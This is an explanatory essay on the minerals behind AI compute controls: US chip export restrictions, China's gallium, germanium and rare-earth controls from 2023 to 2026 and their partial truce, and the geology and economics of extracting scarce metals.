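# Would cheap automated mining and refining end the mineral chokepoints behind AI compute controls?

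## Compute controls and the minerals used in making chips

Compute governance means influencing who can build or run advanced AI by controlling, tracking or limiting computing hardware. "Compute" means computing power, which for the most advanced AI comes from tens of thousands of specialised processors connected in a data centre. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable processors and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which build some of those machines, have added their own restrictions.

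These chip controls rest mainly on manufacturing tools and fabrication, where the United States and its allies control the steps that few others can perform. Chip factories and data centres also need gallium, germanium, rare earths and very pure silicon, and China controls most of the scarce steps in supplying these materials, though the United States is the leading producer of very pure quartz. Each side can therefore withhold something the other needs. How long China keeps this leverage depends partly on the cost of extracting the same elements elsewhere from lower-grade ore or industrial waste.

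### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through hardware. The paper argues that, of the inputs to AI (hardware, data, algorithms and skilled people), only hardware scores highly on four properties at once.

Large AI computing clusters are hard to hide from satellites because of the size of the buildings they need. One cluster has 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors and, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, draws more than 25 megawatts without cooling. A government could still put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found the building would not know from that alone which models run in it.

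Hardware is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Once an algorithm is published, any number of people can use it at the same time. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable. Regulators can count chips, rate them by operations per second, memory and the speed of the links between them, and write rules in those units. The EU's AI Act similarly applies its systemic-risk rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

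The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. A handful of firms control several of the steps, and new capacity takes years to build. Sastry and colleagues treat this concentration as supporting the other three properties, since a regulator who wants to count chips or stop a shipment has few factories to monitor. A change in mining could affect this property more directly than the others.

### From quartz to data centre

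Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps across many countries, according to Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). The silicon starts as quartz. Smelters remove the oxygen to get raw silicon, which refiners purify into polysilicon. China accounts for 79% of raw silicon and 75% of high-purity polysilicon, according to *From Mine to Microchip*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Solar cells also use polysilicon, so China's share of the grade that chipmakers buy may not be 75%.

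Crystal growers melt the polysilicon in a crucible and draw out a single large crystal, which they saw into wafers. The crucible has to be nearly as pure as the melt, so manufacturers fuse it from high-purity quartz. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) defines this as natural quartz with under 100 parts per million of impurities; the best grades have under 10. The US producers are two companies, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Firms in Japan and South Korea make most of the world's wafers.

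Meanwhile, a designer draws the circuit using specialised software from the United States and its allies. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chip) in figures from 2021 to 2023 that Sastry and colleagues collected. In the next step, lithography, a machine projects the design onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

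Fabrication means building the circuit layer by layer in a factory called a fab. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of contract manufacturing at "10 nanometres" and below, and Samsung had the rest. These numbers are now labels for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. China's SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2023 with a Huawei phone chip. TSMC had begun producing 3-nanometre chips at industrial scale the year before.

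An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply most of this memory. TSMC also leads in the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor on one base. The finished modules go into servers, many of them in data centres owned by a few large cloud companies.

Khan, writing before the 2022 rules, supported the case for controlling chipmaking tools by pointing to China's spending. Of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies, 65% went to fabs and 17% to designers, with only 8% for equipment and materials. A country that builds fabs but not the machines to fill them has to import the machines. Khan argued that if China were denied them, it would have to keep importing finished chips, which exporters could then restrict by user and purpose. Khan's list of chokepoints does include "materials", but these are photomasks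 and photoresists made by specialist firms in allied countries, not ores.

### What is in the processor and what is around it

Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) found no gallium, germanium or rare earths in an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor released in 2020. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025), by contrast, gives the impression that the GPUs used to train AI models contain gallium arsenide. For *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk and colleagues took the A100 apart, ground the parts to powder, dissolved the powder in acid and identified 32 elements by the light they emit in a hot plasma. They chose one of their three acid treatments partly to detect gallium. Copper made up about 1.37 kg of the roughly 1.5 kg module, nearly all of it in the heatsink. Silicon came to 13.4 grams, of which 3.7 were in the chip package.

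That does not prove there is none. Tantalum, another target of the same treatment, is missing too, and chipmakers add some elements in amounts far too small for this kind of test to detect. CSIS's *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains* gives the example of germanium, minute quantities of which help electrons move faster in silicon chips. A fab cannot simply skip the layer that contains germanium, but a small stockpile would easily cover the need. The claim that AI processors are made of gallium still looks wrong.

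Most of the minerals in dispute are elsewhere in the data centre, or in the factory:

| Material | In the processor | In the factory and its tools | Elsewhere in the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | The wafer | Test wafers | Ordinary chips and power electronics |
| High-purity quartz | None | Crucibles for growing silicon crystals | Glass for optical fibre |
| Gallium | Traces at most | Little | Power converters; lasers that send data down fibre |
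| Germanium | Very thin silicon-germanium layers | Germane gas, used to lay those layers down | Core of optical fibre |
| Rare earths | None found | Magnets in precision motors; polishing powders | Magnets in fans, hard drives and generators |

Data centres are a growing source of demand for gallium. FP Analytics reports International Energy Agency estimates that building them could raise world demand by 2030 by up to 11% for gallium, about 3% for rare earths and about 2% for copper. China made 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), one of the US Geological Survey's yearly commodity sheets. Some buyers could switch to other materials. Silicon carbide does much of what gallium nitride does in power electronics, with different performance, and indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in infrared lasers at certain wavelengths. Schnebele sees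 no effective substitute in many defence uses, so a gallium cut-off would affect armies in some areas where it might not affect cloud companies.

Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, ranks fibre optics as the largest US use of germanium, followed by infrared optics, then semiconductors and solar cells. China is the leading producer, though Tolcin warns that few producers publish figures and that estimates are hard to verify. CSIS put China's share of refined germanium at about 60%, well below its share of gallium.

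China's share of rare earth production depends on the stage. Johnston, in *Rare Earths*, estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69%. For the rare earths used in magnets alone, the IEA puts China's share at 60% of mining in 2024, 91% of refining and 94% of finished magnets. A new mine in another country therefore reduces dependence on China less than it seems to if its concentrate still has to go to China for separation.

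### Grade, resource, reserve and by-product

Arguments about replacing a mineral supplier often use four mining terms. Grade is the share of a rock or waste stream that is the wanted element. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, averages 50 parts per million of gallium, or 50 grams per tonne. A resource is a concentration of material that someone could extract profitably now or might be able to in future. A reserve is the part of a resource that someone could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. A by-product is a metal that producers recover only while making something else. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, and germanium is a by-product of processing zinc ore or coal.

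Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina. Bauxite contains only 50 grams of gallium a tonne, too little to justify mining it for the gallium alone, so the amount available depends on world demand for alumina. How much of that is recovered depends on how many refineries have installed the extra equipment.

Reserves, for their part, are as much a fact about costs as about geology. In its *USGS's Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026 (2026)*

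The Survey sorts material that falls short of a reserve into further classes. The lowest is "other occurrences", which are too poor to count as a resource, though the Survey calls the lower boundary "obviously uncertain". If extraction gets cheaper, material moves up through these classes even though nothing in the ground has changed.

Countries other than China also have the ore, but they mainly lack working facilities and prices high enough to run them at a profit. Brazil has 21 million of the world's 85 million or more tonnes of rare-earth reserves, and mined about 2,000 tonnes in 2025. The world's bauxite resources contain over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand years of output at the present 900 tonnes a year.

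### When a supplier becomes a chokepoint

A large market share does not by itself give a supplier power over its customers. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, conclude that China's restrictions on gallium and germanium between 2023 and 2025 moved prices sharply but did not give it sustained leverage over the United States.

A supply step is a chokepoint when very few parties control it, buyers have no ready substitute, replacing it takes a long time, and stocks are small. CSIS uses much the same criteria to rate minerals' "disruption potential", and it rates gallium highest among the semiconductor materials.

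The last two conditions together determine how long a complete cut-off causes a shortage. If a replacement takes R months and buyers hold S months of stock, the shortage lasts R − S months. If S is larger than R, there is no shortage, and the only harm is the cost of the stock and any effect of panic on prices.

For example, US gallium consumers held 3,400 kg at the end of 2025 and had used 19,000 kg over the year, so S is about 2.1 months. If a new source took two years to deliver, the gap would be about 22 months. The true cover may be longer, because Schnebele estimates that the country imported 25,000 kg of gallium metal in 2025, about 6,000 kg more than it used, even though a Chinese ban was in force for most of the year. If the surplus stayed in the country, in warehouses outside the count of consumer stocks, S is closer to six months.

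Most cut-offs are partial, so stockpiles last longer because buyers use them only to replace the missing supply. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, removed as much as 40–50% of the world's supply of neon, which chipmakers use in lithography lasers. Prices surged, but CSIS recounts that the large chipmakers drew on reserves and changed their processes to use less neon, and a year later prices were almost back to their pre-war level. Although supply was concentrated, two of the other conditions were not met.

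Replacing a lost supply takes longer than building a new plant, because chipmakers must also test and approve the plant's output. When Japan restricted exports of hydrogen fluoride, an etching chemical, to South Korea in 2019, Korean firms turned to domestic production and to suppliers in other countries, and their chip industry avoided serious damage. Experts still worried about the quality of the Korean product, and chipmakers are generally reluctant to use unvetted suppliers. Opening a new mine takes even longer, an average of 16 years from discovery to production according to the International Energy Agency. Adding a recovery circuit to a refinery that already handles the ore avoids most of that wait.

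The same subtraction works for the chip controls, with very different numbers. R for an extreme ultraviolet machine could be many years, judging by how long ASML took to develop one. S is the stock of machines and processors a country already owns, which loses value over time, whereas gallium stored for two years is as useful to a factory as it was on the first day. Falk and colleagues put the working life of a heavily used data-centre GPU at one to three years. Even if the chips never wore out, a developer with a fixed number of them would fall behind. The compute that went into notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, and at that pace the developer would have a sixteenth of the compute it needed to keep up after two years.

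## Mineral controls traded against chip controls, 2023 to 2026

On 3 July 2023, nine months after the United States restricted sales of advanced processors to China, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. From that August, exporters had to tell the ministry who would use the metal and for what, and wait for permission. Over the next three years the two governments tightened their controls in turn, suspended some in a truce and kept the rest. Shipments did not closely follow the legal changes. China sold no gallium metal to the United States for more than a year before it banned such sales, and none for about a year after it suspended the ban.

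### From licences to a ban

China's Export Control Law dates from 2020, before the mineral controls of this period. It authorises "countermeasures" against countries that abuse export controls in ways that harm China, and claims authority over what happens to Chinese goods abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) contrasts this with China's older practice of punishing trading partners by refusing their exports, such as Norwegian salmon in 2010 and Philippine bananas in 2012. Until 2023, Chinese export controls mostly covered weapons and related technology.

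Nath and Bean, in *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls*, date the next licences to October 2023 for graphite and August 2024 for antimony, a metal used in ammunition and infrared sensors. They and Carnegie think the ministry also used the application forms to learn which foreign companies depended on Chinese metal. In December 2023 China stopped exporting the machinery for making rare-earth magnets. Carnegie compares this to the US controls on chipmaking tools, because a country without the machines must keep buying the magnets.

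On 2 December 2024 the United States published another round of restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. China responded the next day with Announcement No. 46. Its first clause banned exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, to US military users or for military purposes. Under the second clause, which applied to every US buyer, China would not "in principle" permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and would examine graphite buyers more strictly, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China also wanted to stop companies in third countries from passing these goods on to US buyers, though Carnegie doubted that it could enforce this.

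In early 2025, China restricted mineral exports in response to US tariffs rather than chip rules. In February, it restricted five more minerals, including tungsten and indium. On 4 April, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Carnegie had warned in February that a cut-off of rare-earth magnets was the most worrying step China could take, because no supply chain outside China could replace the lost supply.

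The dispute returned to chips on 30 September 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the chip controls, published its Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. On 9 October China announced its broadest mineral controls so far, adding five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and some processing technology. For the first time, the controls also covered products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). The United States had long used the same method for semiconductors.

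### What the truce suspended

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, and in November each government suspended part of its controls for a year. When the suspensions expired, both governments renewed them for about two months.

| Measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China: licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | In force |
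| China: no dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| China: no gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to any US buyer | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| China: licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| China: no dual-use exports to 16 US entities | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November; licences still required |
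| United States: Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China: controls on five more rare earths, technology and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China extended both the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth rules and the pause on its gallium and germanium ban, but on separate days and to different dates. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the rare-earth extension on 9 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ministry extended the suspension for those entities the same day. The extension for gallium and germanium followed on 24 November.

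Trade in these minerals was still restricted. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), interprets the extension as pausing restrictions aimed at the United States while leaving the general licensing system unchanged. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the clause on military users stayed in force throughout. In 2026, a civilian laser manufacturer could apply for Chinese gallium, but a US radar manufacturer had no more legal access to it than in early 2025.

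### What crossed the border

Few such applications appear to have succeeded. Chinese export data show no gallium metal going to the United States after June 2023, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). Three unnamed people told Reuters that China approved a shipment around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Two of them said it was less than one tonne, which would last the United States under three weeks at its 2025 rate of consumption.

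Nath and Bean found no reports of China blocking a transaction before September 2024, but Chinese customs recorded no gallium or germanium going to the United States in all of 2024. Both can be true if the ministry left applications undecided or exporters stopped applying. Either way, the licensing requirement had the effect of a ban well before China imposed one, and a buyer who looked only at the text of the law would have overestimated the supply at some times and underestimated it at others.

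US buyers turned to Canada and Japan, which mostly supply recycled gallium. This allowed the United States to import more gallium than it used in 2025 despite the ban. China's gallium exports to other countries became erratic, going from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to 3 kilograms in April 2026. Demand for an industrial metal does not normally change that much, so the monthly figures probably reflect when the ministry approved licences more than what customers wanted.

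Germanium exports fell more steadily. By Tolcin's figures, China exported 36,656 kg of the metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18,787 kg in the same months of 2024 and 7,520 kg in those of 2025, a fall of almost 80% over two years. The 2023 figure is probably high because buyers stocked up in anticipation of the licences. US imports of germanium metal rose from 14,000 kg in 2022 to 22,000 kg in 2023.

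Those US imports barely changed in 2024, at 21,000 kg, although Chinese customs recorded no direct sales. They fell to 7,000 kg in 2025, once the ban applied. Chinese metal may have kept reaching the United States through other countries until the ban made intermediaries cautious. Carnegie thought in early 2025 that traders had probably evaded the controls this way, but it did not measure the flow.

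Rerouting Chinese germanium through Belgium and Germany could have offset only part of the ban's effect on the United States in 2025. The two countries had together supplied about half of US germanium metal in the preceding years, and each took 26% of China's exports up to September. If companies there had sent all of it on to the United States, the total would have been about 3,900 kg, compared with a fall of 14,000 kg in annual US imports.

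The fall in imports of germanium metal also overstates the loss to data centres, because makers of optical fibre use germanium dioxide and tetrachloride. The metal goes mainly into infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites and radiation detectors. US imports of the dioxide rose by 55% in 2025, to 17,000 kg of contained germanium, which Tolcin attributes to buyers trying to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canada. Combined imports of metal and dioxide fell by a quarter.

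The controls have affected AI companies more through lasers. China has also restricted indium exports since February 2025, so a data-centre laser manufacturer that switches from gallium arsenide to indium phosphide still depends on Chinese licences.

According to Asia Times, the head of Lumentum, a US maker of optical components, said in July 2026 that the indium phosphide shortage could become worse than the memory chip shortage. Rising demand is a large part of the cause, since orders from Nvidia and the big cloud companies have grown from hundreds of lasers to hundreds of millions. Chipmakers in the United States and Britain said they could still get enough of the controlled minerals, but with more paperwork and at higher prices.

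### The squeeze on Japan

In November 2025, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi warned parliament that Japan might face an "existential threat" if China attacked Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) dates the slowdown in Chinese mineral shipments to Japan to late 2025. In January 2026, China formally restricted dual-use exports to Japan and, according to Asia Times, explicitly tied the measure to Japan's position on Taiwan.

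China's rare-earth exports to Japan fell by 51% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while its rare-earth exports to the world fell by 16%. Asia Times applies the 51% to all rare earths, but Sputnik's *中國對日稀土出口上半年驟降51%，鏑鋱出口量歸零* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, applies it only to the seven that need licences. Chinese shipments of gallium and germanium to Japan nearly stopped. Japan received neither metal in January or February, one shipment of gallium in May, and nothing in June.

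Other suppliers did not make up the difference. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material from all countries in the first half of the year, down 82%, according to Japanese finance ministry figures reported in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). Japanese companies had looked for supplies in the United States, Australia and Vietnam. They had also had longer to prepare than most, because Japan had a rare-earth dispute with China in 2010.

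China's rare-earth magnet exports to Japan fell in 2026 while those to the United States and South Korea grew. Japan received 128 tonnes in June, compared with more than 200 tonnes a month up to February. Exports to the United States that month were 38% higher than a year earlier, and those to South Korea had almost tripled, according to Sputnik's *日媒：中國對日稀土磁體出口持續低迷，6月僅128噸* (2026), which again cites Japanese press reports. Part of that growth is recovery from June 2025, only two months after China's export licensing began. Magnet shipments to Japan rose to 212 tonnes in August, but China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) reports that they were still down 17% year on year, and that unwrought tungsten shipments were down 95%.

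China still allowed some sales. An industry source in the Japanese reports said China would consider licences for high-performance magnets only when a car factory or similar buyer was about to stop production. Other sources told Nikkei that China approved some sales to keep Japanese companies from leaving its supply chain. If so, the ministry was restricting supply enough to hurt buyers, but not enough to make replacing it profitable. Chinese authorities were also concerned with what happened to magnets after sale. In May they detained two Fuji Electric employees on suspicion of illegally exporting motors and other products containing rare-earth magnets.

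The squeeze has a second effect on the United States, which has relied on Japan for recycled gallium. Japanese refiners can process scrap from around the world, but they also bought some of their gallium from China.

### "Rocks" and "chips"

Carnegie explains the dispute by where each country sits in the supply chain. In its account, China is building leverage upstream, where it can hold back raw materials that many industries need. The United States has a strong position downstream, which depends on the intellectual property of American and allied companies and on allied governments' willingness to enforce the same rules.

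China's mineral controls and the US chip controls have different weaknesses. Refined gallium is much the same whoever sells it, so traders can move it through third countries, and other refineries can in time produce it. Each time China withholds a mineral, it gives customers a reason to pay for those refineries. Carnegie therefore called China's advantage "potent" but "potentially eroding", and expected the December 2024 ban to raise prices without causing mass disruption. Chips are harder to copy, but smugglers can move them too. Chinese companies can also use larger numbers of weaker chips at a higher cost, or design models that need less computing. Carnegie concluded that the US controls had delayed China's AI development without halting it.

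The forecast about gallium and germanium has held up well. The erosion has been slower than the argument implies, and the Japanese case suggests why. Carnegie mostly considered bans, but a government that grants licences one at a time can ease restrictions before its customers stop relying on it. Carnegie also counts AI chips among the products for which certain rare earths are fundamental, but Falk and colleagues found none in the A100. The pressure on Washington comes from carmakers and arms manufacturers, who need magnets.

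### How much of the easing minerals explain

The best evidence that mineral pressure changed US chip policy is the Affiliates Rule. China's October 2025 controls came nine days after the rule was published, and both governments suspended their measures that November. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the US suspension to 10 January 2027, the date China had chosen for its rare-earth rules. The matching dates are difficult to explain except as an exchange. But the rule was a new expansion of US controls, and suspending it left in place the older restrictions that the United States had enforced in September 2025.

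Rare earths probably mattered far more here than gallium or germanium. The December 2024 ban on those two metals evidently didn't deter BIS, which published the Affiliates Rule nine months later. Nath and Bean cite a US Geological Survey projection that losing both metals would cost the US economy $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of a year's output. A truce came about three weeks after the rare-earth controls of October 2025. But the bargain also included tariffs and farm purchases, and nobody outside the talks can say how much each contributed to the result.

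US permission to sell the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor for training and running AI models, is weaker evidence of a trade between mineral and chip controls. Trump said after the 2025 summit that he would allow the sales, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives two other possible motives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months, and the arrangement put a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States to China.

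China's conduct also counts against the idea that it had traded minerals for H200s. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible and both governments as still scrutinising the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed processors to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them.

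The limit on H200s in mainland China during 2026 was largely Chinese policy. A government that had used scarce leverage to get these chips would normally buy them, but China may have wanted the option to buy them, or a precedent for looser rules, while it protected its own chipmakers.

In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls while the mineral truce was still in place. A BIS rule that took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. China had threatened to retaliate against such measures, but five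 days after the rule took effect it extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban.

AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) links the tougher US line to Huang's resignation that month over an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. China's hold over minerals was the same before and after the resignation, so the policy change suggests that lobbying and domestic politics had shaped much of the earlier policy. The comparison is imperfect because the scandal also pressured the administration to look strict, and Congress was already pushing for tighter rules. China may also be saving its response for January. Rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war, and a former Chinese foreign ministry official told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step".

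The evidence suggests that the threat to rare earth supplies helped China delay one new chip control. It does not show that mineral leverage gained China access to the H200, and that leverage did not prevent the rule on foreign data centres.

### Pax Silica, stockpiles and subsidies

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals, with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Asia Times counts 25 signatories since then. Taiwan has endorsed its principles without signing. Canada has large mineral resources and already refines germanium from Alaskan ore, but it is only an observer. Its relations with Washington have worsened, and Ontario's premier threatened to cut off mineral exports after the United States put 50% tariffs on Canadian goods.

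Governments have also put up money. In August 2026 the US Department of Defense announced a $174 million stake in a gallium plant at an Australian alumina refinery, with Japanese and Australian partners, and the Department of Energy promised $500 million for seven projects in mineral processing and batteries. Japan's government proposed letting its state minerals agency, JOGMEC, invest abroad without waiting for a Japanese company to join. Private buyers can also help by committing to buy from a new plant before it opens. TechRepublic's *G7 Critical Minerals Push Targets AI and Chip Supply Chain Risk* (2026) gives the example of Apple, which committed in 2025 to buy $500 million of magnets from the US producer MP Materials.

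So far these are mostly commitments. Existing recyclers and refiners supplied the gallium that replaced Chinese metal in the United States, and Japan's import figures for early 2026 show that little new dysprosium supply was available.

Stockpiling could help sooner than a new plant, but it has also started slowly. The G7 governments agreed in June 2026 to cooperate more closely on it. The US government's stockpile plan for the 2025 fiscal year, which covered most of the first year of China's ban, allowed sales of up to 5,000 kg of germanium and no purchases. By February 2026 the government had still not published a plan for the following year. The Pentagon has been recovering germanium from the sensors of old Apache helicopters and armoured vehicles.

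The truce makes private investment harder to justify. Nath and Bean warn that a company that builds a graphite plant while China restricts exports could go bankrupt if China lifts the restrictions and floods the market. They would prefer a guaranteed minimum price to a rush of new plants. Paul Slaby, who heads Canada's Semiconductor Council, told Asia Times that a supply chain independent of China would take five to ten years to build, given full cooperation, capital and political will. Feras Alkhalil of the British chipmaker Pragmatic Semiconductor estimates that changing the material in an established chipmaking process can take three to five years.

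## What decides the cost of extracting a metal, and what automation changes

Mineral processors outside China mostly need subsidies or guaranteed prices because their metal costs more than China's. Automation could close that gap if it reduced the costs that cause it. Mining companies have so far automated drilling and haulage the most, and these add most to a metal's cost when the ore is poor. For metals in richer ore, or metals already dissolved in another metal's refinery, chemical processing adds more to the cost than drilling and haulage do.

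### Abundance and ore grade

Most of the elements in dispute are not especially rare. This table compares each element's average concentration in the continental crust with its concentration in a typical ore, both in parts per million.

| Element | Continental crust | Typical ore | Enrichment | Kind of ore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 19 | 50 | 3 times | Bauxite |
| Germanium | 1.5 | About 100 | 70 times | Some zinc ores and coals |
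| Neodymium | 42 | About 7,000 | 170 times | Hard-rock rare-earth ore |
| Dysprosium | 5 | About 40 | 8 times | Clays in southern China |
| Silicon | 282,000 | 467,000 | 1.7 times | Quartz |
| Copper | 60 | 7,000 | 120 times | Copper sulphide |

The copper grade is from *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979), which treats it as typical of an open-pit mine. The grades for germanium, neodymium and dysprosium are round figures because their ores vary widely. The ore at Mountain Pass in California is roughly 7% rare-earth oxides, of which about 12% is neodymium oxide, so it contains about 7,000 ppm of neodymium.

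A metal's abundance is a poor guide to how much of it people can buy. Cerium, the most common rare earth, is as abundant as copper at 60 ppm, according to USGS's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information*. Gallium is twice as abundant as lead by Skinner's figures, yet the world mines more than 4 million tonnes of lead a year and produces about 900 tonnes of gallium.

One ion can replace another in a mineral's crystal structure if the two have a similar charge and differ in size by less than about 15%. A gallium ion is only 9% larger than an aluminium ion, and aluminium is the third most abundant element in the crust, so gallium is spread thinly through aluminium minerals almost everywhere. Lead also replaces potassium in mica and feldspar, but it fits less closely, and it forms its own minerals where hot water or some other unusual process has concentrated it enough.

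Skinner's rough rule is that most elements start to form separate minerals at a concentration of about 0.1%. For gallium the threshold is far higher and rocks practically never reach it, so gallium minerals are among the rarest of all. This means gallium can't be mined the way lead is, by crushing rock and picking out the grains of its mineral.

### Skinner's mineralogical barrier

Skinner, a geologist at Yale, thought that miners would eventually face the gallium problem with every scarce metal. Once they had used up the ores in which copper, for example, forms its own minerals, they would have to mine ordinary rock, where copper atoms are scattered through other minerals. Skinner called the step from ore to ordinary rock the mineralogical barrier.

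The step in energy is so large because of how the copper is held in the rock. A copper mine crushes its ore, floats off the grains of copper sulphide and smelts only those. Ore with 0.7% copper yields a concentrate with up to 30%, so the smelter handles less than 2% of the rock. In ordinary rock, much of the copper is in biotite, a dark mica, and the plant would have to break down all of that mica chemically to free the copper.

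Skinner's estimates for both cases, converted to megajoules per kilogram of copper, are:

| Copper in the rock | Copper in sulphide grains | Copper trapped in mica |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 123 | 852 |
| 0.1% | 584 | 5,680 |
| 0.01% | 5,430 | 56,400 |

At 0.1% copper, the mica ore takes about ten times as much energy as the sulphide ore. A common estimate of the barrier is much higher, at 100 to 1,000 times, because it compares today's ore with common rock and so includes the effect of the lower grade as well as the harder chemistry. In Skinner's own figures, mica-bearing rock at 0.01% copper takes about 460 times as much energy as sulphide ore at 0.7%.

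Nearly all of any scarce metal in the crust lies outside ore minerals, where it is expensive to extract. Skinner estimated that ore minerals hold between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total.

The curve is conceptual, however, because nobody had produced copper from mica on an industrial scale. Skinner took a single published estimate of the energy needed to make alumina from clay with 15.9% aluminium, assumed that mica would behave like clay, and multiplied the figure by 53 for a mica with 0.3% copper. Skinner considered the result optimistic, since it assumes complete recovery and no waste rock to remove. But a process designed for mica might use less energy than one borrowed from aluminium.

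The barrier may not exist in the form Skinner drew. If it does, a chart of how much copper the crust holds at each grade should have two peaks, a small one for ores and a large one for common rock, with little in between. A single broad peak would mean that miners could move down to poorer rock gradually. *Modelling the Skinner Thesis* (Auping, 2014) cites a 2008 analysis by Michael Gerst, who could not tell from production records which shape was right. Auping simulated both under sixteen demand scenarios and found that ore grades fell more slowly with two peaks. So even if Skinner was right about the geology, the decline before the barrier could be gentler than people usually assume.

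Metallurgists still use the underlying distinction. Becker (2024), in *The Importance of Process Mineralogy and Geometallurgy in Enabling the Energy Transition*, applies it to the metals needed for renewable energy, and adds that plants will increasingly have to process ores and mine waste in which the metal is hard to extract because of where it sits. Before designing a process, an engineer needs to know both how much metal there is and which mineral holds it.

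### Substitution, and ores that escape the barrier

H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave the best-known optimistic answer to fears of scarcity. In *Age of substitutability*, a 1975 lecture that became an article in *Science* the following year, they argued that society could replace nearly every scarce material with an abundant one, such as iron, aluminium, glass or plastic, with little loss in living standards. The main exceptions were phosphorus and fossil hydrocarbons. Their argument depended on nearly inexhaustible energy, for which they looked to breeder reactors, fusion and the sun.

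Skinner's conclusions differ from Goeller and Weinberg's, but both treat energy as the real limit. Skinner expected that the energy required might force people to stop mining some metals, and Goeller and Weinberg thought people could manage without those metals.

The physicist Robert Ayres thought they were too hopeful. In *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, he objects to economists' habit of assuming that every barrier can be overcome. Their favourite example is the history of lighting, from torches to fluorescent tubes. Evidence on individual metals is closer to Ayres's position. Scientific American's *Elemental Urgency* reports that Thomas Graedel and colleagues examined 62 metals and metalloids and found none with strong substitutes in all its uses. For a dozen, the alternatives in their major uses were inadequate or did not exist.

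That doesn't refute Goeller and Weinberg, who were writing about a society with decades to redesign its products, not about a chipmaker that needs three to five years to change one material.

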